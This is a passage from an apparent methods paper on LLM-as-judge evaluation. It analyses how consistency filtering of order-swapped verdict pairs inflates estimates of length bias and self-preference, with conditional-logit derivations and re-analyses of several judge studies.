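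A reader who knows a group's filtered win rate and retention rate can use the identity to recover the swap-averaged excess by multiplying the filtered excess by *R*. For the history questions, 25 points times 0.4 gives 10 points. The correction requires each group's retention rate, not just the overall rate.

The rule that filtering never reverses a bias also applies only when the analyst pools all pairs. Many benchmarks compute a win rate for each category and take the unweighted average. Suppose the swap-averaged excess is +10 points in a category with 90% retention and −5 points in a category with 30% retention. The average is +2.5 points. After filtering, the two figures become +11.1 and −16.7, and the average becomes −2.8.

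### Filtering inflates a preference even without position bias

The identity relates the two observed rates only to each other. Comparing either rate with the preference the judge would have without a position effect requires a model of how the judge chooses.

A simple model uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of an event. In this model, the judge picks the longer answer with probability σ(θ + β) when that answer comes first and σ(θ − β) when it comes second. θ is the effect of length, β is the effect of being in the first slot, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>) converts log-odds into a probability. Without a position effect, the judge would pick the longer answer with probability σ(θ).

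The running example comes from this model, with θ = 0.5, β = 1 and the counts rounded to whole pairs. The judge picks the longer answer with probability σ(1.5) = 81.8% when it comes first and σ(−0.5) = 37.8% when it comes second. These average to 59.8%, while the rate without a position effect would be σ(0.5) = 62.2%. Averaging therefore slightly understates the preference, and Liu and colleagues derive a formula for this attenuation.

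Now suppose that the two verdicts are independent draws. The probability of picking the longer answer twice is σ(θ + β) × σ(θ − β), and the probability of picking the shorter answer twice is [1 − σ(θ + β)] × [1 − σ(θ − β)]. The odds that a consistent pair favors the longer answer are the ratio of these two products. Since σ(*x*)/[1 − σ(*x*)] = *e*<sup>*x*</sup>, the ratio is:

*e*<sup>θ + β</sup> × *e*<sup>θ − β</sup> = *e*<sup>2θ</sup>

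The position effect cancels, and the filtered win rate is σ(2θ). In the running example this is σ(1) = 73.1%. (The counts give 73.2% because of rounding.)

The filtered win rate is free of position bias, but it corresponds to a length effect of 2θ in log-odds, when the true effect is θ. This happens because the filter keeps a pair of judgments only when both votes go to the same answer, which squares the odds. For example, odds of 1.65 to 1 (62.2%) become 2.72 to 1 (73.1%).

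Position bias does not cause this inflation. If β is zero, the judge picks the longer answer 62.2% of the time in either slot. Two independent verdicts then agree on only 53.0% of pairs, and the filtered win rate is still 73.1%. The inconsistent pairs in this case all come from randomness, and dropping them makes a mild preference look strong. When the preference is weak, the filter roughly doubles the excess over 50%. With θ = 0.1, for example, the win rate rises from 52.5% to 55.0%.

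### Conditional logit and the factor of two

Statisticians have used a filter of this kind for decades, with a correction for the doubling. *Analysis of Covariance With Qualitative Data* (Chamberlain, 1980) considers data in small groups, such as siblings or repeated observations of one person, where each group has its own unknown tendency toward a "yes". Estimating every group's tendency along with the effect of interest generally gives the wrong answer for that effect, even with an unlimited number of groups. Chamberlain's solution, now called conditional logit, avoids estimating the tendencies. It takes the number of "yes" outcomes in each group as given and finds the effect that best predicts which members of the group had them (*Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effects*, 2018).

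A swap pair is a group of two verdicts. A verdict is a success if the judge picks the first slot. The group's own tendency is the position effect, which may differ between pairs of answers. The explanatory variable is +1 when the longer answer is first and −1 when it is second. A group has exactly one success when the judge picks the same answer both times, because the answers trade slots between verdicts. Groups with zero or two successes are the inconsistent pairs.

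Chamberlain shows in a later handbook chapter that when one member of a group of two has a success, the probability that it is a particular member depends only on the effect times the difference in the explanatory variable, because the group's own tendency cancels out. For a swap pair the difference is 1 − (−1) = 2, so the probability is σ(2θ), as in the derivation above. Conditional logit then divides the log-odds by 2 to recover θ. In the running example, the log-odds among consistent pairs are ln(309/113) = 1.006. Half of this is 0.503, which gives a win rate of 62.3%, very close to the 62.2% that the judge would show without a position effect.

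So an analyst can legitimately drop the inconsistent pairs, as long as they use the doubled difference. Reporting 73.2% as the judge's rate of preferring longer answers skips that step. An ordinary logistic regression with a separate intercept for every swap pair has the same error. It estimates θ as 1.006, exactly double the conditional estimate. This doubling agrees with Andersen's result for groups of two, which Chamberlain reports.

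The discarded pairs can be used to estimate position bias. The same algebra, with length and position exchanged, shows that the odds of an inconsistent pair favoring the first slot are *e*<sup>2β</sup>, so β is half the log of those odds. In the running example, half of ln(509/69) is 0.999, close to the true value of 1. Liu and colleagues likewise estimate each judge's position effect using conditional logistic regression on swapped verdicts.

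Whether inconsistent pairs carry information about the effect of length depends on the scale used to measure that effect. Kartsonaki and Cox compare two models for matched pairs with yes-or-no outcomes. In the logistic model, pairs whose members have the same outcome carry no information about the effect. Here the outcome is whether the judge picked the first slot, so those are the inconsistent pairs. The linear model defines the effect as a difference between two probabilities. In the running example, the judge picked the first slot more often when the longer answer was shown first than when it was shown second, by (309 − 113)/1,000, or 19.6 points. This difference is twice the swap-averaged excess, and its denominator includes the inconsistent pairs. Established theory therefore supports filtering only for estimating θ on the log-odds scale, not for reading a filtered win rate as a probability.

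Chamberlain identifies two weaknesses of the method, and both apply to judges. The method estimates an effect on the log-odds but not the average change in probability across a population, because that change also depends on the group tendencies, which the method does not estimate. It also requires outcomes within a group to be independent, given the explanatory variable and the group's tendency.

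### When both orders contain the same error

That independence is doubtful for swap pairs, because the judge reads the same two answers both times. If one answer contains an attractive phrase or an obvious mistake, it will push both verdicts toward the same answer. The group tendency in the conditional model does not account for this, because it represents a preference for a slot rather than for an answer.

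At the opposite extreme, all the randomness in a judgment comes from the pair of answers and is the same in both orders. Each pair has an error ε, drawn from the standard logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped and symmetric around zero. The judge picks the longer answer if θ + β + ε is above zero when that answer comes first, and if θ − β + ε is above zero when it comes second. The win rates in the two orders are still 81.8% and 37.8%, with an average of 59.8%, and only the correlation between the two verdicts has changed.

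If β is positive, the judge picks the longer answer twice whenever it picks that answer in the less favorable second slot, which has probability σ(θ − β). It picks the shorter answer twice with probability σ(−θ − β). The filtered win rate is therefore:

σ(θ − β) / [σ(θ − β) + σ(−θ − β)]

With θ = 0.5 and β = 1, this is 0.378/(0.378 + 0.182), or 67.4%. The retention rate is 56.0%, higher than the 42.2% for independent errors. Dividing the 9.8-point excess by 0.560 gives 17.4 points, which matches the identity.

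For small θ, the identity also gives a general formula. Near 50%, log-odds are about four times the excess, so filtering also multiplies the slope of the log-odds by 1/*R*. Averaging multiplies the slope by 1 − *t*², where *t* = tanh(β/2) is the probability that the judge picks the first of two evenly matched answers minus the probability that it picks the second. With shared errors, *R* is 1 − *t* at θ = 0, so the slope after filtering is (1 − *t*²)/(1 − *t*) = 1 + *t*, which is 1.46 at β = 1. With independent errors, *R* is (1 − *t*²)/2, so the slope after filtering is 2.

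The next table varies the strength of the position effect and keeps θ at 0.5, which means the judge would prefer the longer answer 62.2% of the time if there were no position effect. The percentages in brackets show how often the judge picks the first of two evenly matched answers.

| Position effect β | Swap-averaged | Filtered, shared errors | Filtered, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (50%) | 62.2% | 62.2% | 73.1% |
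| 1 (73%) | 59.8% | 67.4% | 73.1% |
| 2 (88%) | 55.3% | 70.6% | 73.1% |
| 3 (95%) | 52.3% | 72.1% | 73.1% |

Position bias pulls the swap-averaged rate down toward 50%. With shared errors, it also pushes the filtered rate up toward 73.1%. With independent errors, the filtered rate is 73.1% even without position bias. At β = 1, the averaged rate is about 2.5 points below the correct 62.2%, while the filtered rate is 5.2 points too high with shared errors and 10.9 points too high with independent ones. At β = 3, the averaged rate is about 10 points too low and the filtered rate is 10 or 11 points too high, so neither is clearly better. In this model, averaging gives the better estimate unless the judge picks the first slot almost every time.

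Halving the log-odds, which is right for independent errors, overcorrects when the errors are shared. At β = 1, the filtered log-odds with shared errors are 0.727. Halving that gives a win rate of 59.0%, which is further below 62.2% than the simple average.

### Which kind of error real judges make

Most judges probably lie between the two extremes. If the win rates in each order are held fixed, a positive association between the two verdicts raises the retention rate and therefore, by the identity, lowers the filtered win rate. In the running example, as the association increases from zero to its maximum, the retention rate rises from 42.2% to 56.0% and the filtered win rate falls from 73.1% to 67.4%.

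An analyst can therefore compare the observed retention rate with the rates predicted for the two extremes. Let *q* be the share of verdicts that go to the favored slot, and suppose that neither kind of answer is preferred overall. If verdicts are independent, the retention rate is 2*q*(1 − *q*). If errors are shared and the position effect is the same for every pair, all inconsistent pairs favor the same slot, and the retention rate is 2(1 − *q*). The table shows both predictions, which we calculated from the forced-choice results that Zarei and colleagues obtained with the summaries placed before the article. The second column comes from a test in which they repeated identical prompts on 50 of their articles.

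| Judge | Verdicts that differ between identical calls | *R* if independent | Observed *R* | *R* if shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 46.7% | 54.1% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 45.0% | 51.4% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 48.3% | 67.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9% | 50.0% | 76.3% | 99.0% |

All four judges fall between the predictions for independent and shared errors. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini are closer to the prediction for independent errors, and the other two are slightly closer to the one for shared errors. The prompt layout can change where a judge falls. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first slot twice on 52.25% of pairs and the second slot twice on 1.00%. If its errors were independent, it would have picked the second slot twice on about 6% of pairs, and if they were shared, on none.

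Ordinary randomness could account for much of GPT-OSS-120b's inconsistency. Its verdicts differed on 14.9% of identical calls and on 23.7% of swaps, and it hardly favored either slot overall. This is close to the case of β = 0, where a filter described as a fix for position bias mostly removes noise.

A repeatable judge need not make the same error in both orders. GPT-4o-mini almost never changed its verdict on an identical prompt, yet its retention rate is near the prediction for independent errors. Swapping the answers creates a new prompt, and a judge can give a fixed verdict on each prompt while its errors on the two are largely unrelated. Norman and colleagues make a similar point with Qwen 3 8B, which agreed with itself across repeated runs more than any other judge they tested (0.992), but whose choice of slot departed from an even split by 19.2 points.

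Lowering the temperature therefore does not settle which formula applies. Feng, Meng and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B 40 items under 48 prompt wordings, in both orders, with four calls for each combination. At a temperature of 1, two identical calls disagreed about 35.4% of the time. Even if order had no effect, this randomness alone would limit the retention rate to about 65%. At a temperature of 0, disagreement fell to 0.6%, but the measured dependence on wording rose nearly fivefold.

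They explain this with the example of a judge that leans slightly one way under one wording and slightly the other way under another. At a high temperature, the judge gives mixed verdicts under both wordings. At a low temperature, it gives the same verdict every time under one wording and the opposite verdict every time under the other. The same could happen with two display orders, so a consistency filter could still overstate a bias even if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same prompt.

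The comparison of retention rates assumes that the position effect is the same for all pairs. If the effect varies from pair to pair, retention can be low even when the errors are shared. An observed rate between the two predictions could therefore come from several mixtures of noise, shared error and varying position effects, and these mixtures imply different corrections to the filtered win rate.

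## Which comparisons turn out inconsistent

The retention rate shows how many pairs a filter drops, but not which ones. Studies that describe the inconsistent pairs suggest that inconsistency depends on what the judge thought of the answers, although they differ on what those pairs have in common. The remaining pairs may therefore not be a fair sample of the judge's latent preferences.

### Close calls

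Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, studied 15 judges across more than 150,000 evaluations. On MT-Bench, the judges compared answers from 30 models with those of a fixed opponent, Vicuna-13B, and saw each pair in both orders. The share of pairs they judged consistently ranged from 57% (Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro) to 82% (GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

Judges were least consistent on models that won about half of their comparisons with Vicuna, and became more consistent as the win rate approached 0% or 100%. Every judge followed this pattern, though many individual data points did not. Shi and colleagues conclude that judges are more consistent when two answers differ more in quality.

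Their measure of quality, however, comes from the judge's own verdicts. A model gets one point for each pair it wins in both orders and half a point for each tie or inconsistent pair. The quality gap is the distance between its average score and one half. Under forced choice, that average is the swap-averaged win rate, which cannot differ from 50% by more than half the retention rate. A gap of 40 percentage points therefore requires the judge to be consistent on at least 80% of the model's pairs, whatever causes the inconsistency in the rest.

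This could mislead if, for example, a software fault made the judge inconsistent on 10% of pairs for one model and 50% for another. If each model won 80% of its consistent pairs, their win rates would be 77% and 65%, and their quality gaps would be 27 and 15 points. The model with more inconsistent pairs would seem closer to Vicuna in quality, even though the fault had nothing to do with quality.

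The quality gap also summarizes a model's record over many questions, so it cannot show whether the inconsistent pairs within that record were the close ones. In a regression on the MT-Bench results, leaving out the gap raised the unexplained variation in consistency by 25%, about as much as leaving out the judge's identity. Some of that increase must come from how the gap is defined.

The JudgeBench results of Norman and colleagues avoid this circularity, because one answer in each pair is objectively right and the other wrong. The difference in quality is large, but it can be hard to see. Most judges changed their verdicts more often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Two of the exceptions, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also the most accurate judges on JudgeBench. The two benchmarks differ in other ways too, but this pattern suggests that consistency depends more on a judge's ability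 to tell two answers apart than on the actual difference in quality.

If so, how close a pair is depends partly on the judge. An analyst who wants to correct for the filtering by giving more weight to the remaining close pairs would need to know which pairs that judge found close. Human quality ratings would be an imperfect substitute.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether answer length predicts consistency and found almost no relationship. On MT-Bench, leaving average answer length out of the regression raised the unexplained variation by only 0.1%. This offers limited reassurance for a study of length bias, because a judge with that bias would respond to the difference in length between two answers, and the regression included only their average length. The regression also held the quality gap constant. If a judge favors long answers, models that write them win more often, so the quality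 gap already includes the effect of length and controlling for it hides that effect.

### Similar wording is a poor predictor

Zarei and colleagues compared inconsistent and consistent pairs by the cosine similarity of the two summaries in each pair, a measure that does not depend on the verdicts. They turned each summary into a list of numbers with an embedding model and compared the two lists. A cosine of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, as they would for identical texts.

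Across the eight combinations of judge and prompt layout, 3,412 results were inconsistent and 6,188 were consistent. The average cosine similarity was 0.876 for inconsistent pairs and 0.868 for consistent ones, a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations. If both groups follow a bell curve, a random inconsistent pair would be more similar than a random consistent pair only about 53% of the time. The groups differed even less on a second measure, which compares sentence meanings as graphs of who did what.

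The difference varied across combinations. In the three with the most reversals, the inconsistent pairs were more similar by about 0.02 (0.880 versus 0.860 for DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first). In the other five, the difference ranged from −0.003 to 0.007.

These results are compatible with those of Shi and colleagues, because wording and quality can vary separately. Changing one digit can make a summary wrong while leaving its text almost identical, and two summaries that share few phrases can be equally good. The studies also covered very different ranges of quality. Shi and colleagues compared models as weak as Dolly and as strong as GPT-4 with the same opponent. Zarei and colleagues compared four capable models that had summarized the same article at about the same length, so nearly all of their pairs were close in quality. A relationship that is obvious across a wide range of quality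 may not show up in such a narrow one.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that a judge chooses by position when it must name a winner and the two summaries differ little in quality. This can happen on almost any of the pairs. Their data fit this explanation but do not test it directly, because the study had no human ratings of the summaries.

Texts were more similar in pairs that judges called equal. When the prompt offered "Equal", three of the judges chose it in both orders for a total of 404 pairs, whose average cosine was 0.893. The average was 0.865 for pairs in which these judges named a winner both times, whether or not it was the same one. The difference is 0.38 standard deviations, more than three times as large as the one between inconsistent and consistent pairs. By this measure, the inconsistent pairs from the forced-choice runs resemble consistent pairs more than they resemble pairs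 that judges call equal, which is another reason to doubt that an inconsistent pair is simply an undeclared tie.

### The prompt helps decide which pairs are affected

A reversal also depends on where the answers appear relative to the rest of the prompt. The table shows how often each judge picked the same slot twice in Zarei and colleagues' forced-choice runs.

| Judge | Article first: first slot twice | Article first: second slot twice | Summaries first: first slot twice | Summaries first: second slot twice |
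|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

In seven of the eight combinations, the judge favored the slot next to the article, which is the first slot when the article comes before the summaries and the second when it comes after them. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with the article first. A statement such as "this judge prefers the first answer" may therefore hold for only one prompt template.

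The layout also changes which pairs a filter would drop. Of the same 1,200 pairs, DeepSeek-V3.1 was inconsistent on 639 with the article first and 392 with the summaries first, so at least 247 pairs were inconsistent only with the article first. For GPT-5-mini, at least 258 pairs were inconsistent only with the summaries first. Two teams that filtered the same answers with the same judge but used different layouts could end up with quite different data.

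Inconsistency also varies with the criterion being judged. In Zarei and colleagues' runs with separate criteria, written analyses and an "Equal" option, the median disagreement rate across the eight combinations was 42.7% for informativeness, 15.3% for factual consistency, 10.3% for coherence and 4.0% for fluency. Informativeness, the least stable criterion, requires a judge to weigh one set of facts against another when two summaries are the same length.

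Although the inconsistency rate for fluency was low, a filter could still leave few fluency verdicts, because judges mostly called the summaries equally fluent in both orders. The same summary won twice in at most 11.2% of pairs on fluency, compared with between 11.9% and 68.6% on informativeness. Informativeness therefore had the most disagreement and also supplied most of the clear winners.

### When the feature itself changes consistency

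The pairs described so far are all hard to judge. Filtering distorts a bias estimate most directly when the feature under study, such as length or authorship, affects which pairs are kept. To test for this directly, researchers could change that feature without changing the substance of the answers, then compare the number of consistent pairs before and after.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) comes close to such a test. Its benchmark, TraceJudgeBench, includes 200 pairs of answers to questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. Both answers in a pair have the same content, but one also has a citation block with source titles and evidence. In other versions, the altered answer has only some of these elements, or only extra text that adds nothing. The judge may pick either answer or call a tie.

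The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last column, which is not in the paper, shows what the reported percentages imply about how many pairs have the same winner in both orders, assuming 200 pairs with two verdicts each.

| What one answer contains in addition | Altered answer wins | Plain answer wins | Tie | Pairs with the same winner twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence numbers | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
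| Source labels | 28.2% | 0% | 71.8% | At most 28% |
| Full citation block | 51.5% | 0% | 48.5% | 3% to 51.5% |
| Extra text without content | 0% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 99.5% |

A filter that requires the same winner in both orders would discard every pair with added sentence numbers and nearly none with padding. The original questions and answers are the same in both cases, so the added feature must cause the difference in retention. Filtering here is nearly the same as removing ties. Under forced choice, the judge would have to pick a winner in the tied pairs too, and we can't tell from these percentages how consistently it would do so.

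Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always preferred the plain answer to the padded one, as did GPT-5.5 (99.5%) and DeepSeek V4-Flash (92.2%). These pairs would easily pass a consistency filter, but they would show a bias against length, whereas GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 showed a bias toward longer answers in 2023 with padded lists.

Zhao and colleagues also tested for order effects by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash two identical plain answers in both orders. Every verdict was a tie, in 1,200 comparisons for Claude and 400 for DeepSeek. Order did matter when one answer had citations. GPT-5.5, which was not in the identical-answer test, picked the cited answer 2.7 percentage points more often in one order than in the other, and the gaps for Claude and DeepSeek were among the largest in the study. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the citations cause the order effect, rather than a general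 preference for one position.

The test does not support so broad a conclusion. A judge that is allowed to call a tie can easily recognize two identical texts and do so. Two plain answers with the same content but different wording would be a fairer comparison, and they might also produce order effects. The test does rule out a judge that picks a slot regardless of what the answers contain.

Across 1,200 verdicts per judge on pairs with a full citation block, the plain answer won at most 0.3% of the time. A judge that picks the same slot in both orders votes for the plain answer once, so judges must have done this extremely rarely. When order changed a verdict, it almost always changed between "cited answer" and "tie". A pair with one tie and one vote for the cited answer still favors the cited answer, so a filter that drops such pairs discards evidence of the bias.

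TraceJudgeBench shows that an analyst can't assume a feature has no effect on consistency. However, it concerns citations in short factual answers and does not establish that length or authorship has a similar effect.

### Differences between judges

Judges also differ in how strongly they favor a slot. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first slot's share of wins on MT-Bench was from one half. Across 21 judges, this difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Models from the same family can differ too, as Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125.

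A judge can score low on this measure and still be inconsistent on many pairs, because preferences for the first slot on some pairs can cancel out preferences for the second slot on others. The table compares the two measures for six of the judges. Test-retest reliability is a judge's agreement with itself when it sees the same prompt again, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Position bias | Verdicts changed by swapping, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, JudgeBench | Test-retest reliability, MT-Bench |
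|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 9.5% | 12.1% | 0.917 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 13.7% | 19.6% | 0.889 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.888 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |

MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3 8B changed nearly the same share of verdicts on MT-Bench, but probably for different reasons. MiniMax M2.7 had the lowest test-retest reliability of the 17 judges and little overall preference for either slot, so ordinary randomness may explain many of its changes. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability. A filter would drop a similar number of pairs for each judge, but it would mostly remove noise from MiniMax M2.7's results and position effects from Qwen 3 8B's.

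Under forced choice, a position bias of 0.192 would require at least 38.4% of pairs to be inconsistent, about twice the rate that Norman and colleagues report for Qwen 3 8B. But MT-Bench allows ties. If ties count in the total but not as wins, they lower the first slot's win rate even when the judge prefers neither slot, so some of the reported position bias may reflect how often a judge declares a tie.

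Preferences about length vary with the material as well as the judge. Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges on MT-Bench. Zarei and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25 for summaries of uncontrolled length, and about 0.16 even after matching the lengths. Both studies included GPT-4o-mini. Length might therefore barely affect which of a judge's pairs are consistent in one dataset but noticeably affect it in another.

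Judges with similar retention rates may keep different pairs. If two judges are each consistent on 75% of a dataset, their filtered sets may share as little as half of the dataset. In Shi and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo had similar consistency on MT-Bench, at 70% and 75%, but GPT-3.5-Turbo disagreed with the GPT-4 models on around 40% of individual verdicts. If an analyst filters each judge's verdicts separately and then compares the judges' biases, part of the difference may come from the pairs rather than the judges.

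Judges can disagree about a feature, as they did in *mimeo* (Kassis, 2026). The study gave an AI agent profiles of well-known experts, and four judges decided which of two answers sounded more like the expert. Some answers drew on a profile compiled from the expert's published work, and others on a model's stereotype of the expert. Each judge compared the same 112 pairs in both orders. Claude Opus 5 gave 37% of its votes to the answers based on published work and Grok 4.6 gave them 41%, and both significantly preferred the stereotype. DeepSeek V4 (47%) and GPT-5.6 (51%) showed no clear preference.

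A vote share close to 50% can mean that a judge has no preference between the two kinds of answer, or that its verdict changes with their order so often that averaging hides a preference. Kassis reports that the judges often contradicted themselves when the order was swapped. In any such study, the judges with the most visible preference will tend to be the more consistent ones, even if the others share it. Reporting each judge's retention rate next to its vote share would help readers tell the two explanations apart.

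### Self-preference on items the judge gets wrong

Uncertainty can also look like bias where there is none. To measure harmful self-preference, researchers often count how often a judge picks its own answer when a competitor's is better. A judge that can't tell the answers apart and guesses will pick its own about half the time. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that harmful self-preference persists particularly on questions the judge itself answers badly. This could happen because the judge favors its own mistakes or because it is guessing.

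Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a baseline to separate these explanations. They replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and kept the competitor's answer. The judge no longer had an answer of its own to favor, but the question was just as hard. They then subtracted the probability the judge gave the replacement from the probability it had given its own answer. Any self-preference should make the difference positive.

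*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* applied this test to the setups of four earlier studies, with 16 models and 9 datasets. Only 51% of the earlier examples remained statistically significant, and 44% of the experiments showed no self-preference or a negative one. The paper is inconsistent about what another figure, 89.6%, refers to. The introduction describes it as the average share of measured self-preference that uncertainty accounts for, while the abstract applies it to the examples that remain significant.

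The results on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, show how much the baseline can change the picture:

| Judge | Average probability given to its own inferior answer | Difference from another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

Qwen2.5-0.5B has the strongest self-preference of the four by the uncorrected measure. But it gave another model's inferior answer the same probability as its own, close to 50%, which is what one would expect from guessing. Qwen2.5-32B chose its own inferior answers much less often, but more than half of that rate remained after the correction.

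Zarei and colleagues used a different baseline and found no self-preference in GPT-OSS-120b, the one judge they could test. With the article first, it gave its own summaries a win rate of 55.1%, and the other three judges gave the same summaries 55.3%. With the summaries first, the figures were 53.7% and 54.8%.

The 51% figure does not estimate how much self-preference a consistency filter would remove. Roytburg and colleagues selected questions by whether the judge's answer was worse, not by whether its verdict stayed the same when the answers swapped positions. A consistency filter does remove many verdicts on which the judge was unsure, but it keeps some guesses that stay the same by chance. It also removes some verdicts that reflect a real preference too weak to overcome the effect of position.

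In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, a judge's own answer is always worse than a competitor's. The judge compares the two answers in both orders, then repeats the comparison with an equally poor answer from another model in place of its own. Because of a mild self-preference, the judge consistently chooses its own answer in 10 pairs that it would otherwise have judged inconsistently.

| | Judge's own inferior answer | Another model's inferior answer |
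|---|---|---|
| Inferior answer picked twice | 14 | 4 |
| Better answer picked twice | 36 | 36 |
| Inconsistent | 50 | 60 |
| Inferior answer's share of all verdicts | 39% | 34% |
| Inferior answer's share after filtering | 28% | 10% |

If the analyst looks only at the judge's own answers, filtering seems to reduce self-preference from 39% to 28%, because it removes verdicts that depended on answer position. Measured against the baseline, however, the judge's preference for its own answers grows from 5 points to 18. Filtering removes some of the uncertainty that resembles self-preference but magnifies the real self-preference that remains, so it cannot replace a baseline.

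## Comparisons of filtered with full data

Few studies of judges report a bias estimate both with and without a filter. Most of those that do examine self-preference or position bias rather than length bias, and some filter on something other than display order. They still show how much filtering can change an estimate in practice, and in which direction.

### Choices between human and model-written text

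Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI AI Bias*, tested whether language models favor things that other language models have described. They gave a judge two descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which to recommend. A second experiment used scientific abstracts. The judge saw every pair in both orders. With one prompt, GPT-4 chose GPT-4's product descriptions 88% of the time, while human research assistants chose them 28% of the time.

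Laurito and colleagues also explained how position bias can hide a preference. For example, a judge might pick whichever text comes first in 80% of pairs and the model's text in 90% of the rest. Each text would win half the verdicts in the first group, so the model's text would win 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% overall. They noted that the true preference could be as high as 90%.

The 90% is a filtered win rate at a retention rate of 20%, so the latent preference again depends on the dropped pairs and could be anywhere from 18% to 98%. An observed 58% could therefore be consistent with a strong preference in either direction.

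Real judges may come close to this example. Llama-3-70b picked the first product description in 83.07% of trials, so it was consistent on at most 33.9% of pairs, and its swap-averaged win rate for the model's text was at most 67%. The paper also reports that Llama-3-70b chose GPT-4's descriptions 79% or 89% of the time, depending on the prompt that produced them. Both figures exceed 67%, so they can't come from the same trials as the 83.07%. The 83.07% is compatible with the results for GPT-3.5's descriptions, which won 64% or 59% of the time. If it comes from one of those runs, the filtered win rate would be at least 91% for the 64% run or 77% for the 59% run.

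The human baseline depends on how the paper counts undecided answers. The research assistants chose GPT-3.5's abstract in 114 of 249 comparisons, the human abstract in 100 and neither in 35. The paper keeps the undecided answers in the total and reports a 46% win rate for GPT-3.5, which looks like a mild preference for human writing. Dropping the undecided answers, or counting each as half a win, gives 53%. This is the fairer figure to compare with the models' win rates, which leave out invalid answers.

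### Do models favor their own text?

The version of the study published in 2025 also covered film summaries, and the same five models wrote and judged the texts. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the public data to ask whether a model favors its own text more than other models favor it.

The results for each kind of item form a grid with five rows for the models that wrote the text and five columns for the judges. Each cell gives the share of valid trials in which the judge chose the model's text over the human one. Żatuchin's measure, the own-model premium, is the average of the five cells in which a model judges its own text, minus the average of the other twenty. Each model appears in those five cells once as writer and once as judge, so neither a model whose text every judge likes nor a judge that likes all model-written text raises the premium.

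Across the three grids, the premium was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin also reassigned which judge counted as each writer's "own" in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of them gave a premium at least as large. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a premium of 3.4 points, so it could have missed a smaller one. Żatuchin discloses a commercial interest in the question, owning a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

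These results use all valid trials. For 27 runs, Żatuchin also had data on how often the judge chose the first text, and used it to separate consistent pairs from inconsistent ones. The share of inconsistent pairs ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%. Dropping them changed the win rate for the model's text by 14.5 percentage points on average and by 42.4 at most. A 42.4-point change is possible only if the filter removes about 85% of the pairs and nearly all the remaining ones favor the same side.

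Four rows had enough data to compare a model's verdicts on its own text with other judges' verdicts on that text:

| Text | Own model minus other judges, all trials | Own model minus other judges, consistent pairs | Inconsistent pairs, own model | Inconsistent pairs, other judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, products | −19.5 points | +1.9 points | 72% | 26% |
| Mixtral 8x22B, products | +12.1 points | +0.2 points | 26% | 58% |
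| GPT-4, papers | Near zero | −3.5 points | 28% | 26% |
| GPT-4, films | Near zero | −8.8 points | About 42% | 53% |
| Mean | −2.6 points | −2.5 points | 42% | 41% |

Each row compares different judges on text by the same writer. The 26% refers to other judges reading Llama's text, although Żatuchin's wording could suggest that Llama was less consistent on its own descriptions than on other models' descriptions. Llama was even less consistent on Mixtral's product descriptions than on its own, picking the first text 92% of the time.

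Judged on all trials, Llama seems to dislike its own writing. It chose its own descriptions 63% of the time, while the other judges chose them about 82.5% of the time. Dividing each excess over 50% by the retention rate gives filtered win rates of about 96% for Llama and 94% for the others. The judges nearly agreed on the pairs they judged consistently, and differed mainly in how often position decided the verdict. (Żatuchin writes that position pulls Llama's rate down from 83% to 63%, but the 83% appears to be the other judges' unfiltered rate.)

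Mixtral's apparent self-preference has a similar explanation. Suppose that Mixtral and the other judges all chose Mixtral's text in 88% of the pairs they judged consistently. Mixtral was consistent on 74% of pairs and the others on 42%, so Mixtral's excess over 50% would be 38 × 0.74 = 28 points and the others' would be 38 × 0.42 = 16 points. The 12-point gap could come entirely from the difference in retention.

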